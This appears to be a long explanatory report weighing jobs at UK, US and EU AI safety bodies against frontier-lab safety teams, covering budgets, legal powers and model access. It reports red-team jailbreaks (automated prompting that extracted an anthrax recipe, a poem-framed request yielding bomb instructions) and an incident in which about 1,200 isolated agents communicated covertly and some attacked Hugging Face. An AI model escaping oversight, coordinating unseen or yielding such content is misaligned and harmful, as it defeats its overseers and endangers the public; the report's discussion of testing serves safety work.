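# Government AI safety institutes as an alternative to frontier labs for safety researchers

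## The state institutes and the case for working in one

An AI safety institute is a government body whose scientists and engineers test advanced AI systems and study the dangers they may pose. Britain and the United States each set one up in 2023, and both governments have since removed "safety" from the name. The British body is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 its official title was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but the model assessments it published in 2026 use the abbreviation CAISI.

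Most of the systems in question come from a handful of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs also employ safety researchers. A skilled researcher who wants to make AI less dangerous can therefore apply to the company that builds a model or to the state body that tests it, and it is far from obvious which job does more good.

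### Founding and size

The AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, that the three told him AI was advancing at a pace that surprised even them. He announced the institute that November at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and later said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". When a lab tells a minister that its new model is safe, the minister needs government staff who can check. AISI describes its purpose as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

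Washington had much the same problem. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that has costed CAISI's work in detail, labs keep much of what they know about their models secret because they compete with one another, and what does come out tends to circulate among specialists without reaching government departments. In IFP's best example, from the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but kept it from the general public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Weeks later, the agency that defends America's critical infrastructure still had no access to the model. CAISI exists to close such gaps, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing.

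The two bodies differ greatly in size. AISI reported having over 100 technical staff (AI Security Institute, mid-2026). It had a budget of £66 million a year and priority use of a public supercomputing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. The Star reported in May 2026 that the government's backing was £360 million, which must be a total for several years, since it would last more than five at the current rate. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) assigns to testing new systems and developing technical standards. If AISI spent it over three years, its annual budget would rise by about 60 percent.

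CAISI received about $10 million in fiscal year 2026 and in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). IFP's figure is $15 million because it also counts half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's allocation at about an eighth of AISI's annual budget. That is a fairer comparison than the one newspapers have sometimes made between the $10 million and AISI's £360 million, which covers several years.

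NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes six small teams and gives no headcount. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs roughly $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million would pay for fewer than thirty people and leave nothing for computing. None of the six teams was hiring at the end of September 2026, and CAISI hires only US citizens. Its funding could grow. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal year 2027, and Jay Obernolte, the congressman whose bill would write CAISI into law at $20 million a year, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. For most people choosing in late 2026, though, a job at a state institute would be in London.

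Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar bodies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten countries besides Britain that have one.

### What the staff do

The institutes are best known for model evaluations, tests with a defined task and some way of scoring the result. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. A safeguard evaluation measures how much effort an outsider needs to get the model to produce something its maker trained it to refuse.

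A lab usually gives an institute access to a model for testing before its public release, under a voluntary agreement, which is a contract or memorandum from which the lab can withdraw. Institutes need no agreement to test open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. CAISI's assessments in 2026 include two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and later GLM-5.2, from Z.ai.

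Running the tests is difficult. A model's score depends heavily on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and lets it work through a task in many steps, so evaluators have to try several arrangements before they can trust a low score. High scores need checking too. IFP describes evaluators going through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem or merely tried every possible answer, and whether a failure came from the model or from a badly written question. CAISI's staff have written about the related problem of cheating in tests of AI agents, which are models that act on their own over many steps.

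In May 2026, four AISI staff tested a chatbot's safeguards in front of a New York Times reporter. They asked it in various ways for the ingredients of the bioweapon anthrax, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment and a step-by-step recipe. Xander Davies leads this red team, which plays the attacker to find weaknesses. He and his colleagues had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The team passes such results to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

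To test capabilities, AISI has built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed it much faster. The pace of the work can be exhausting. AISI released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. No other government body outside the United States had access to it.

Work at CAISI is more like that of a measurement laboratory, as one would expect from its parent agency, NIST. In December 2025, NIST advertised for people to examine evaluation instruments, including benchmarks and automated scoring, and to explain the results to non-technical readers (NIST, 2025). The Frontier Assessment team works on ways to credit partial progress on hard tasks and to compare what different models cost for the same result. It also writes briefings for the rest of the government.

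Researchers interested in alignment can work on it at AISI without becoming full-time testers. AISI lists alignment (how reliably AI systems behave as intended) and control (how to oversee a system that may be somewhat misaligned) among its research areas, and it has more than £15 million to give out in grants. Its researchers also published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people. CAISI offers less research of this kind. The closest match among its six team descriptions is Agent Security, whose work includes assessing the risk of reward hacking, where a system gets a high score without doing what the designers wanted.

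### Regulators, non-profits and the labs' own teams

Neither institute can set rules for companies or penalise those that break them, as a regulator can, and a lab can decline to be tested. In the American car industry, one agency both tests and regulates. Staff of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash cars into walls, publish the data and use it to set national standards. AISI only does the testing, on models that labs have agreed to provide.

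The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of a power to stop a dangerous system as one of ten gaps in the UK's safeguards. The committee wants to give that power to a new regulator, separate from AISI. Under its plan, summarised in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator could pause high-risk training or prohibit a release. AISI researchers still couldn't stop a system themselves, but their evidence would go to a regulator that could.

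Non-profit evaluators are harder to tell apart from a state institute. METR, a research organisation in California, also tests frontier models and needs the labs' consent to do so. The main advantage of a state institute is its closeness to government. AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. At the end of November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to MPs about the danger of AI that improves itself without human direction, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that he asked AISI to publish the letter it had sent to brief him. Few charities brief a prime minister, but the position also requires discretion, and AISI keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies.

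Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He was promoting his own bill at the time. His argument about capacity fits AISI much better than CAISI, which has $10 million a year. His argument about clearances doesn't fit either institute especially well, because his bill would give the reviews to the National Security Agency, while CAISI's task is to lead unclassified evaluations.

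A lab's safety team works on the same models inside the company, so its members can learn how a model came to behave as it does and press for changes while it is still in training. Accounts differ on how much of this AISI's staff see. According to The Star, they receive no information about how the leading models are trained and created, while AISI claims "privileged access" to the companies' "development approaches". Both accounts may be roughly true if the labs describe their methods only in general terms.

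A lab's safety team lacks distance from the product. It reports its findings to an employer who wants to sell the model, and who both sets the safety threshold and judges whether the model meets it. Outside researchers keep finding holes that these teams have left. For example, a group of Italian academics got bomb-making instructions out of a model by writing the request as a poem. Such failures don't necessarily mean that lab staff are bad at their work, because an attacker needs to find only one hole they missed.

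### The argument for an institute, and for a lab

The case for choosing a state institute over a lab rests on five premises:

1. The institute's staff can see enough of frontier models to do useful work.
2. What they find changes what labs or governments do.
3. The institute's remit, meaning the tasks and risks that the government has officially given it, stays on the risks that the researcher cares about.
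4. The institute lasts. No government closes it, starves it, redirects it or restrains it before the work has had time to matter.
5. The researcher adds more there than at a lab, and does so without helping to build frontier models.

All five premises are matters of degree, and the first four depend on one another, so weakness in one reduces the value of the others. Excellent access achieves little if nobody acts on the findings, and a finding that persuades ministers this year may be ignored after a change of government. Whether the premise about remit holds also depends on the researcher. Someone who worries mainly about AI-assisted bioweapons could be content at CAISI, which focuses on cyber, biological and chemical risks, but someone who worries about losing control of AI systems might find little to do there.

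Only the last premise compares the two employers. Even if the other four hold, the lab could be the better choice, and an institute with middling access and an insecure budget could be the better choice if the lab post were worse. Much depends on replaceability, meaning how much of the researcher's work the next candidate for the post would have done anyway. The clause about not helping to build frontier models reflects a separate worry that safety work makes a model more reliable and so easier to sell, which speeds up the race the researcher wanted to slow. This worry also applies to institutes. Davies, the red-team leader, says of the companies that they "actually strengthen their system with us", and a stronger system is also a better product. Still, a tester in London is further from the training run than a lab employee, and a researcher who thinks the effect is negligible can drop the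 clause and keep the rest of the argument.

The argument for working at a lab instead is that labs make the models, and the people who can make a model safer are the ones who can change it. Safety researchers at a lab need no voluntary agreement to see a model, can work on it for months before outside testers get it, and do not have their work depend on the next election. Unless a law takes the decision away from them, company executives decide whether to release a model, so a respected colleague may influence them more than a thorough outside report. Anthropic decided on its own to withhold Mythos from the public, before AISI had published anything about it. And if careful people avoid the labs, less careful people will do the same work.

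That case also has a weakness, because it assumes that executives will listen when safety costs money. The former employees who gave evidence to the Commons committee described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons to keep quiet.

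## Legal power over developers

A law can take a decision away from executives who would rather not listen. Statutory power is authority that an act of a legislature gives to a public body, and a company must obey it whether or not it agrees. People tend to discuss it as one thing that an institute either has or lacks, but at least four separate powers matter when the company makes AI models:

1. to demand information, such as the results of a lab's internal tests or an account of an accident
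2. to obtain a model and test it
3. to publish what the tests show
4. to delay a release or stop it

A public body can have the power to demand documents, run a model, or halt a release without having the other two. A body that can demand documents but can't run the model has to trust the lab's account of its own tests. If it can run the model but can't halt a release, its findings may embarrass the company, but the company still decides when to release the model.

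The table shows the legal powers each employer held over developers in early December 2026. It includes the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, because it is the only employer in the comparison whose requests have legal force.

| | Demand information | Obtain a model | Publish findings | Delay or stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | No | No, tests by voluntary agreement | Yes, but needs the labs' goodwill | No |
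| CAISI | No | No, tests by voluntary agreement | Yes, but needs the labs' goodwill | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes, but must protect trade secrets | Yes, mainly after release |
| A lab's safety team | As employees, not by law | As employees, not by law | With the employer's consent | Can advise, but executives decide |

Publishing requires the least legal authority. A government body can publish its own findings without an act of parliament, as CAISI did for the two Chinese open-weight models. It is harder to be blunt about a model that a company shared under a voluntary agreement, because the company can decline to share the next one.

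### AISI and the British proposals

AISI is part of a government department, and no act of Parliament gives it authority over companies. At the Bletchley Park summit, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found in 2024 that some of them had not let AISI do so. Because these companies had broken no law, the committee could do little more than ask the next government to identify them.

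For a long time the government saw no need to change this. In February 2026 MPs were debating the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*, a transcript of the debate, the government held that the Bill was "technology-agnostic" and that AI risks would be dealt with mainly where systems are used, and otherwise through the state's own expertise, including AISI's.

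The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, took a very different view in *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689), published on 18 November 2026. The report lists the lack of any statutory power to access models among ten gaps. According to a summary by the Society for Computers & Law (SCL), the underlying finding is that AISI has the expertise but depends on voluntary cooperation, and that independent evaluators in general have no guaranteed access. Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each company sets a different threshold for what counts as unsafe.

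The committee would require developers of designated high-risk systems to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. The proposed regulator could pause training, prohibit releases, require independent verification and suspend services already running. Developers would have to report both incidents and near misses.

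The committee wants these safeguards to apply while a company is still building a system. A check just before release would have come too late to prevent an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing a large group of AI agents that it had tried to isolate from one another. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, and that around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models.

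None of this is law, because a select committee can only make recommendations. This committee recommends an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The only legislation now before Parliament that might give the state legal power over AI developers is the cyber bill, which has changed a good deal since February.

### What the AI clause in the cyber bill does

According to UK Parliament, ministers introduced the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* in the Commons in November 2025, and MPs passed it on 16 June 2026. The Lords gave it a second reading on 14 July and examined it in committee on 1 and 3 September. At that point it was unclear whether the Bill covered AI models. In an amendment paper published by UK Parliament, Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to one of the Bill's definitions. This was a probing amendment,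 which peers table mostly to make a minister explain what a bill means.

On 12 October, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation that studies AI and society, criticised the announcement. Its public policy lead, Nuala Polo, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that it contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that the plan for incident reporting was only under consideration, and that it might apply to the victims of an attack, such as hospitals and power companies, rather than the firms whose AI had caused it.

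A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled a clause on AI. Accounts of it differ sharply. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, to test their platforms and to make them test their own models, with sanctions for those that don't comply. On this account, the Bill reaches foreign developers through the supply chain because it covers critical suppliers. If a British energy company uses an American model, for example, the model's developer could count as one.

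Miller's *Cyber security*, an article published by the broadcaster LBC about a month later, describes a much smaller power. It says the government may only gather information, and only when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent.

Miller is probably right about when the power applies. He quotes the trigger and wrote after the Lords added AI agents to the Bill. His account also fits the purpose given in Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, which is to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Smith wrote to warn readers about the clause, two days before the main Lords debate. But Miller's firm works in AI security, so he has some reason to want a stronger law and to call this one weak.

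The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Investigators who want to know why an agent escaped would want to inspect the company and test the model, and a request for information achieves little without a penalty for refusing it. The most likely reading is therefore that Smith lists the government's powers while Miller describes when it can use them. Secondary legislation (the detailed rules that ministers make under an act) will settle much of this question, and the government has said that such rules and a consultation with industry will follow.

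On Miller's reading, the clause gives the state a narrow power to demand information. It would not help an AISI researcher who wanted to test a model before its release, since an untested model has not caused an incident. It would also miss most warnings. Miller says his own company's defences stopped an agent that tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems. Under the Bill, the company could choose whether to report that. The government seems unsure what the clause covers. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what it would capture, he said he might have to write to her.

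Polo's complaint is weaker now that some legal power over developers exists. But she still seems right about obligations, because a developer would owe the government nothing until something had gone wrong.

The clause was not in force on 1 December, when ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called the Bill "upcoming". MPs had passed the Bill in June, so their debate in late November must have been about the Lords' changes. Debating those changes is usually the last stage before a bill becomes law.

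### Proposals that went further

Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor who sits in the Lords, proposed three amendments to the Bill (12, 85 and 86) on statutory powers for AISI. Mondaq traces them to incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. The government had its own AI clause in mind, and HC 689 still listed access to models as a missing power on 18 November, which suggests that ministers did not accept his amendments. Tarassenko's amendments matter more to a researcher at AISI than the government's clause because they concerned the institute itself, while the government's clause gives information to "the Government" without specifying which officials will see it.

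Other proposals concerned the power to restrict or shut down AI systems. In early September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. The Labour MP Alex Sobel had already proposed an emergency shutdown power in the Commons, with the support of eleven MPs and Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* noted that the government had not endorsed his proposal.

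A real power to stop an AI system would need substantial legal and technical arrangements. Under *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), the minister could order a data centre operator to shut down an AI system or the whole data centre if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the system had caused or contributed to a compromise of an important network. Operators would have to install equipment for this and rehearse using it, and they could challenge the decision in the High Court.

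Even a power to shut down AI in British data centres would not reach most frontier models, which run in other countries. Andrea Miotti, who runs Control AI, defends the idea on the ground that Britain should be able to shut down dangerous AI on its own soil. But a switch in a British data centre would not stop an attack from an American one or prevent an American company from releasing a model.

### CAISI and the lapse of federal reporting

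CAISI's position is simpler. Companies adopt NIST's standards by choice, and they show CAISI their unreleased models by choice too.

The federal government once had the power to demand information from developers. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national security. The order required companies developing the most powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety test results. Donald Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office in January 2025, which ended the duty to report.

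Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law would not necessarily restore anything like it, because an act of Congress can secure an agency's existence and budget without giving the agency authority over any company. Gottheimer's bill would make reviews mandatory, but CAISI would not carry them out.

Other American officials do have some legal power over the labs. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. It does not require them to submit models for testing, and CAISI has no role in enforcing it. A CAISI evaluator who learns of a serious problem can therefore only tell the company, tell the rest of the government, or publish, the same options a colleague in London has.

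### The EU AI Office

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and it places its heaviest duties on the providers of such models. They must evaluate the models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and must reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these duties through the AI Office, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to use its powers under four articles of the Act.

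Article 91 lets the Commission request the technical documents a provider has to keep and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The Commission has to give its reasons and a deadline.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the documents aren't enough to determine compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can request source code and access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means. It may also appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, so a safety researcher could test a model under this article without joining the Commission's staff.

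Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Refusing to give access to a model, ignoring a request for documents, and answering one with misleading information are each grounds for a fine.

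The British committee says the UK lacks these powers, but they have limits that matter for a tester. The Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, and a company needs no licence to release one. The Office's powers are strongest over models already released. An AISI researcher working under a voluntary agreement may therefore see a model earlier than an official in Brussels who could, in theory, force its withdrawal. To check compliance, the Office has to ask for documents first, and it has to consult a board of national representatives before it tests anything. Companies that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

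By early December 2026 the powers were four months old. That is too little time for a contested case to finish, so it is too early to judge the Office by its fines. Before the Commission fines a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The company can then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

### The lab's own safety team

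A lab's safety staff have no statutory power over their employer, but they usually don't need it to get information, because their job lets them read internal test results and run unreleased models. However, this access is granted by executives whom they may one day have to contradict. Those executives can withdraw it, for example by moving someone to another team or restricting who can read a document.

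Labs differ most plainly from institutes in publishing. A lab researcher who publishes a damaging result without permission could lose their job. The British committee lists weak protection for whistleblowers among its ten gaps. California's law partly closes this gap by forbidding developers to retaliate against staff who work on critical safety risks and report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. This gives a lab's safety staff a legal right that outside testers have little use for, though staff can use it only in serious cases and probably not often in a career.

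A lab can stop a release faster than any regulator can. Anthropic, for example, needed nobody's permission to withhold Mythos. However, this power belongs to the company, and the safety team has only as much of it as the executives allow.

### Whether an institute without powers is toothless

One argument holds that AISI and CAISI have no real power over developers. A lab can refuse a test, as some did in 2024, or agree to one and ignore the result. An institute that needs a lab's permission may also soften its criticism, because it might lose access to the lab's next model if it publishes a harsh report. On this view, a researcher who joins an institute for its independence from the labs is mistaken, since the institute depends on them for nearly everything it tests.

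Defenders of the present arrangement reply that voluntary cooperation yields more than compulsion would. For now, a company can fix the weaknesses that AISI's red team reports. If the same report could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would want to decide what the testers saw, and its engineers would have good reason to say as little as possible. Cooperation is also faster. An evaluation under Article 92 would hardly have reached the board of national representatives in the six days between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and AISI's findings.

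Labs may cooperate more with an institute that has no legal power over them, but nobody has tried both arrangements on the same lab, so this argument rests mainly on expectations about how people would behave. It also conflates whether the testing body should be able to punish labs with whether it should need their permission to test. American aviation treats these questions separately. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and can subpoena witnesses and documents, but its recommendations are not binding, and the power to fine airlines or ground planes belongs to the Federal Aviation Administration. Airlines and manufacturers work closely with the board's investigators, who don't depend on their goodwill to get evidence.

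The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration both regulates carmakers and crash-tests their cars. It buys the cars from ordinary dealers, so no manufacturer can keep a model out of its tests. The nearest equivalent in AI is an open-weight model, which anyone can download. But the models that worry AISI most are often not yet available outside the company, so AISI can test them only if it has a legal right to access them or the company invites it to.

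The case for separation supports the committee's plan, which would oblige developers to give evaluators access, better than it supports the status quo. Parliament could give AISI its own right to obtain models, or give that right to the regulator, which would then ask AISI to do the tests. AISI would probably keep friendlier relations with the labs under the second arrangement, but it would have to persuade the regulator before it could examine a model.

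Narayan made a different case in his October speech, arguing that institutions with deep expertise matter as much as laws. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills before 1833, he said, but they achieved little because the state had nobody capable of enforcing them. It then created a factory inspectorate, at first with just four inspectors for thousands of mills. The point applies to AI, since a right to obtain a frontier model is of little use to an office that has nobody who can test it properly. But the inspectors of 1833 could enter a mill without the owner's permission, while AISI, despite having far more expertise, has no legal power to demand access to a developer's models.

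A stronger objection to giving AISI powers is that companies could leave the UK. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11 percent in the EU. He blames regulation for the delays. Britain depends on American and Chinese models, so losing some of them would hurt. But Britain reached 7 percent without any statute like the EU's AI Act, so AI-specific powers can explain at most part of the gap with the US. Companies also want British customers, which gives the UK some leverage. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data firm Datactic, argues that the UK should consider making transparency a condition of operating there.

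### A lab that refuses, or ignores the result

The EU can fine a lab for refusing a test if the model is on the market. In the US and the UK, refusal has no automatic consequence. An institute there can still test the released version as any customer could, and its government can publicly name the company, as British MPs wanted in 2024. Naming puts more pressure on a company that hopes to sell to hospitals and ministries, and much less on one with a credible excuse for refusing.

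TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that in September 2026 Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until testing in the US was complete. A British statute would not have solved this, because the two American companies would have had to choose between a foreign law and a request from their own president, and they might well have chosen to pay a British fine. Diplomacy helped. Narayan says that the British government worked with the White House to keep AISI's access, and by mid-October AISI again had major American models before their release.

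The committee seems to recognize this difficulty. It wants ministers to publish within three months their objectives for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, including cooperation on access to models, but it also insists that domestic safeguards should not wait for an international agreement. Burnham has asked other countries to accept that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage their risks. Such an agreement would probably help AISI's testers more than a domestic power that the White House opposed.

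A lab may agree to a test and then release the model despite an alarming result. An AISI researcher can take the finding to ministers, who can criticize the company publicly and stop their own departments from using the model but cannot prohibit it. At CAISI, the finding would go to other federal agencies, and the response would depend largely on whether the White House wanted to act. The lab's own researcher has probably argued with the executives for longer than either institute's researcher, and with better evidence, but has failed to stop the release. Unless the danger is grave enough for a whistleblower law to cover it, the lab researcher can either stay and try again or resign.

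Only the AI Office official in Brussels could then ask for the model's withdrawal, and the company would face a fine if it refused. Researchers who care most about the power to stop a release should therefore consider working for the AI Office, or as one of the outside experts it may appoint, before choosing between AISI and a lab. For most others, legal power to inspect models matters more than legal power to stop a release. AISI's staff can inspect models only as long as the labs, and at times the White House, allow it.

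## Access to models

A lab that agrees to a test still decides how much of the model the tester gets. One tester may type questions into the same chat window as the public while another retrains the model and watches what happens inside it, and people call both of these "access". Employers are easier to compare on a ladder, which here has seven rungs, from the least access to the most:

1. Public use: the product as any customer gets it, with all its safeguards.
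2. Pre-release use: the same product before customers can have it.
3. Reduced safeguards: a version that refuses less, because the lab has switched off the filters around it or skipped the training that teaches it to refuse.
4. Visible reasoning: the working that a model writes out before it answers, which companies often hide from customers or summarise.
5. Weights and activations: the weights are the numbers that training sets and that make up the model, and the activations are the values it computes from them while it handles a particular text.
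6. Training data and runs: what the model learned from, along with the records and unfinished versions that training leaves behind.
7. Internal use: sight of how the company itself uses a model that nobody outside has, including what the model has permission to do.

The order is rough. For example, anyone who downloads an open-weight model has its weights without knowing what data its makers used to train it, and a lab can switch off a model's safeguards for testers while keeping its reasoning hidden. The table shows where the three groups of staff fall in this order as of early December 2026.

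| | AISI staff | CAISI staff | Lab safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pre-release use | Usually | Usually, from five companies | Yes |
| Reduced safeguards | From some labs | Frequently | Yes |
| Visible reasoning | Some | Some | Yes |
| Weights and activations | Open-weight models only, as far as is known | Open-weight models only, as far as is known | Yes, if their team needs them |
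| Training data and runs | Some data, mainly for work on safeguards | Some data, mainly for work on safeguards | Yes, if their team needs them |
| Internal use | None known | None known, though CAISI has tested unreleased models | Yes, within company rules |

There is good evidence that AISI tests models before release. On 20 May 2026 a minister told MPs that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, according to the debate text on the parliamentary monitoring site Westminster Brief. On 16 June the Lords heard that AISI had been among a handful of organisations with early access to Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ministers tend to praise an institute they fund, but it made news when a lab left AISI out that September, which suggests that early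 access had become routine.

The best source on CAISI's access is NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models, and developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers need these versions because a model's refusal to explain, for example, how to break into a power station's network doesn't show whether it could.

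AISI's staff have also worked with models whose safeguards were reduced. CyberScoop, a computer security news site, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic gave researchers from both institutes access to their models, training data and classifiers, which are separate programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block whatever looks dangerous. In its September 2025 account of this work, OpenAI mentions versions of its models with some guardrails removed and the written reasoning of its internal safety monitors.

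This work was meant to test safeguards, so the training data was probably used to train the classifiers and would tell institute staff little about how the model itself came to behave as it does. Staff see some of the models' reasoning, according to IFP's account of their work. There is no public information on which labs show them the raw text and which show a summary.

In September 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed letting outsiders check his company from within and promised them "employee-like access". This includes training pipelines and processes as well as finished models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Lab employees must collectively have at least that much access, but no single employee has all of it. OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on accessing and handling sensitive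 information, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports, and a lab researcher whose team doesn't work on a secret model might see less of it than a government tester in London.

### From promises to agreements

Developers were slow to provide the access promised at Bletchley Park. By February 2024, according to the Financial Times, the leading developers were pressing AISI to say which tests it would run, how long they would take and what would happen if it found a risk. In April Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let AISI do anything close to pre-release testing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very hard to put into practice. It is hard because labs often keep changing a model until shortly before launch, which leaves outside testers with either an unfinished version or very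 little time.

AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with its American counterpart. In August the American institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, for access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes then ran their first joint test, on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and published the results in November. In December they published a joint test of OpenAI's o1. Both tests covered biology, hacking and software development, and the Claude test also covered how well the model's safeguards held.

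In December 2025 AISI signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind to share models, data and ideas and to publish together. The main subjects are how to monitor a model's reasoning, how chatbots affect people's wellbeing and what AI may do to the economy. This work suits different researchers than pre-release testing does, because testers have a model for a short time and must report on its dangers before launch, while research partners can spend a year on a question that no launch depends on.

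CAISI's biggest expansion came on 5 May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued, and a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said that they now "reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). Meta, which also trains large models, was not among the five companies. All five agreements provide for evaluation before and after release and for joint research. NIST had renegotiated the older partnerships to match the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI action plan, so a change of policy in Washington can change the access testers get even if the companies stay willing.

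### What the agreements allow

The institutes and companies have published little of the agreements' wording, so outsiders know the terms mostly from announcements and from practice.

No announcement guarantees testers a minimum period. In an executive order signed in June 2026, Trump asked companies to submit advanced models voluntarily for government review 30 days before release, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT. At the end of that month, the government still had no framework for carrying out the order. Thirty days would be much longer than the six that AISI took to publish its findings on Mythos. A short test can prove that a model is able to do something, because one success is enough, but a failure proves much less, since a tester with two more weeks might have found the tools or the prompt that made the model succeed. The institutes gave a similar caution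 about their joint tests in 2024.

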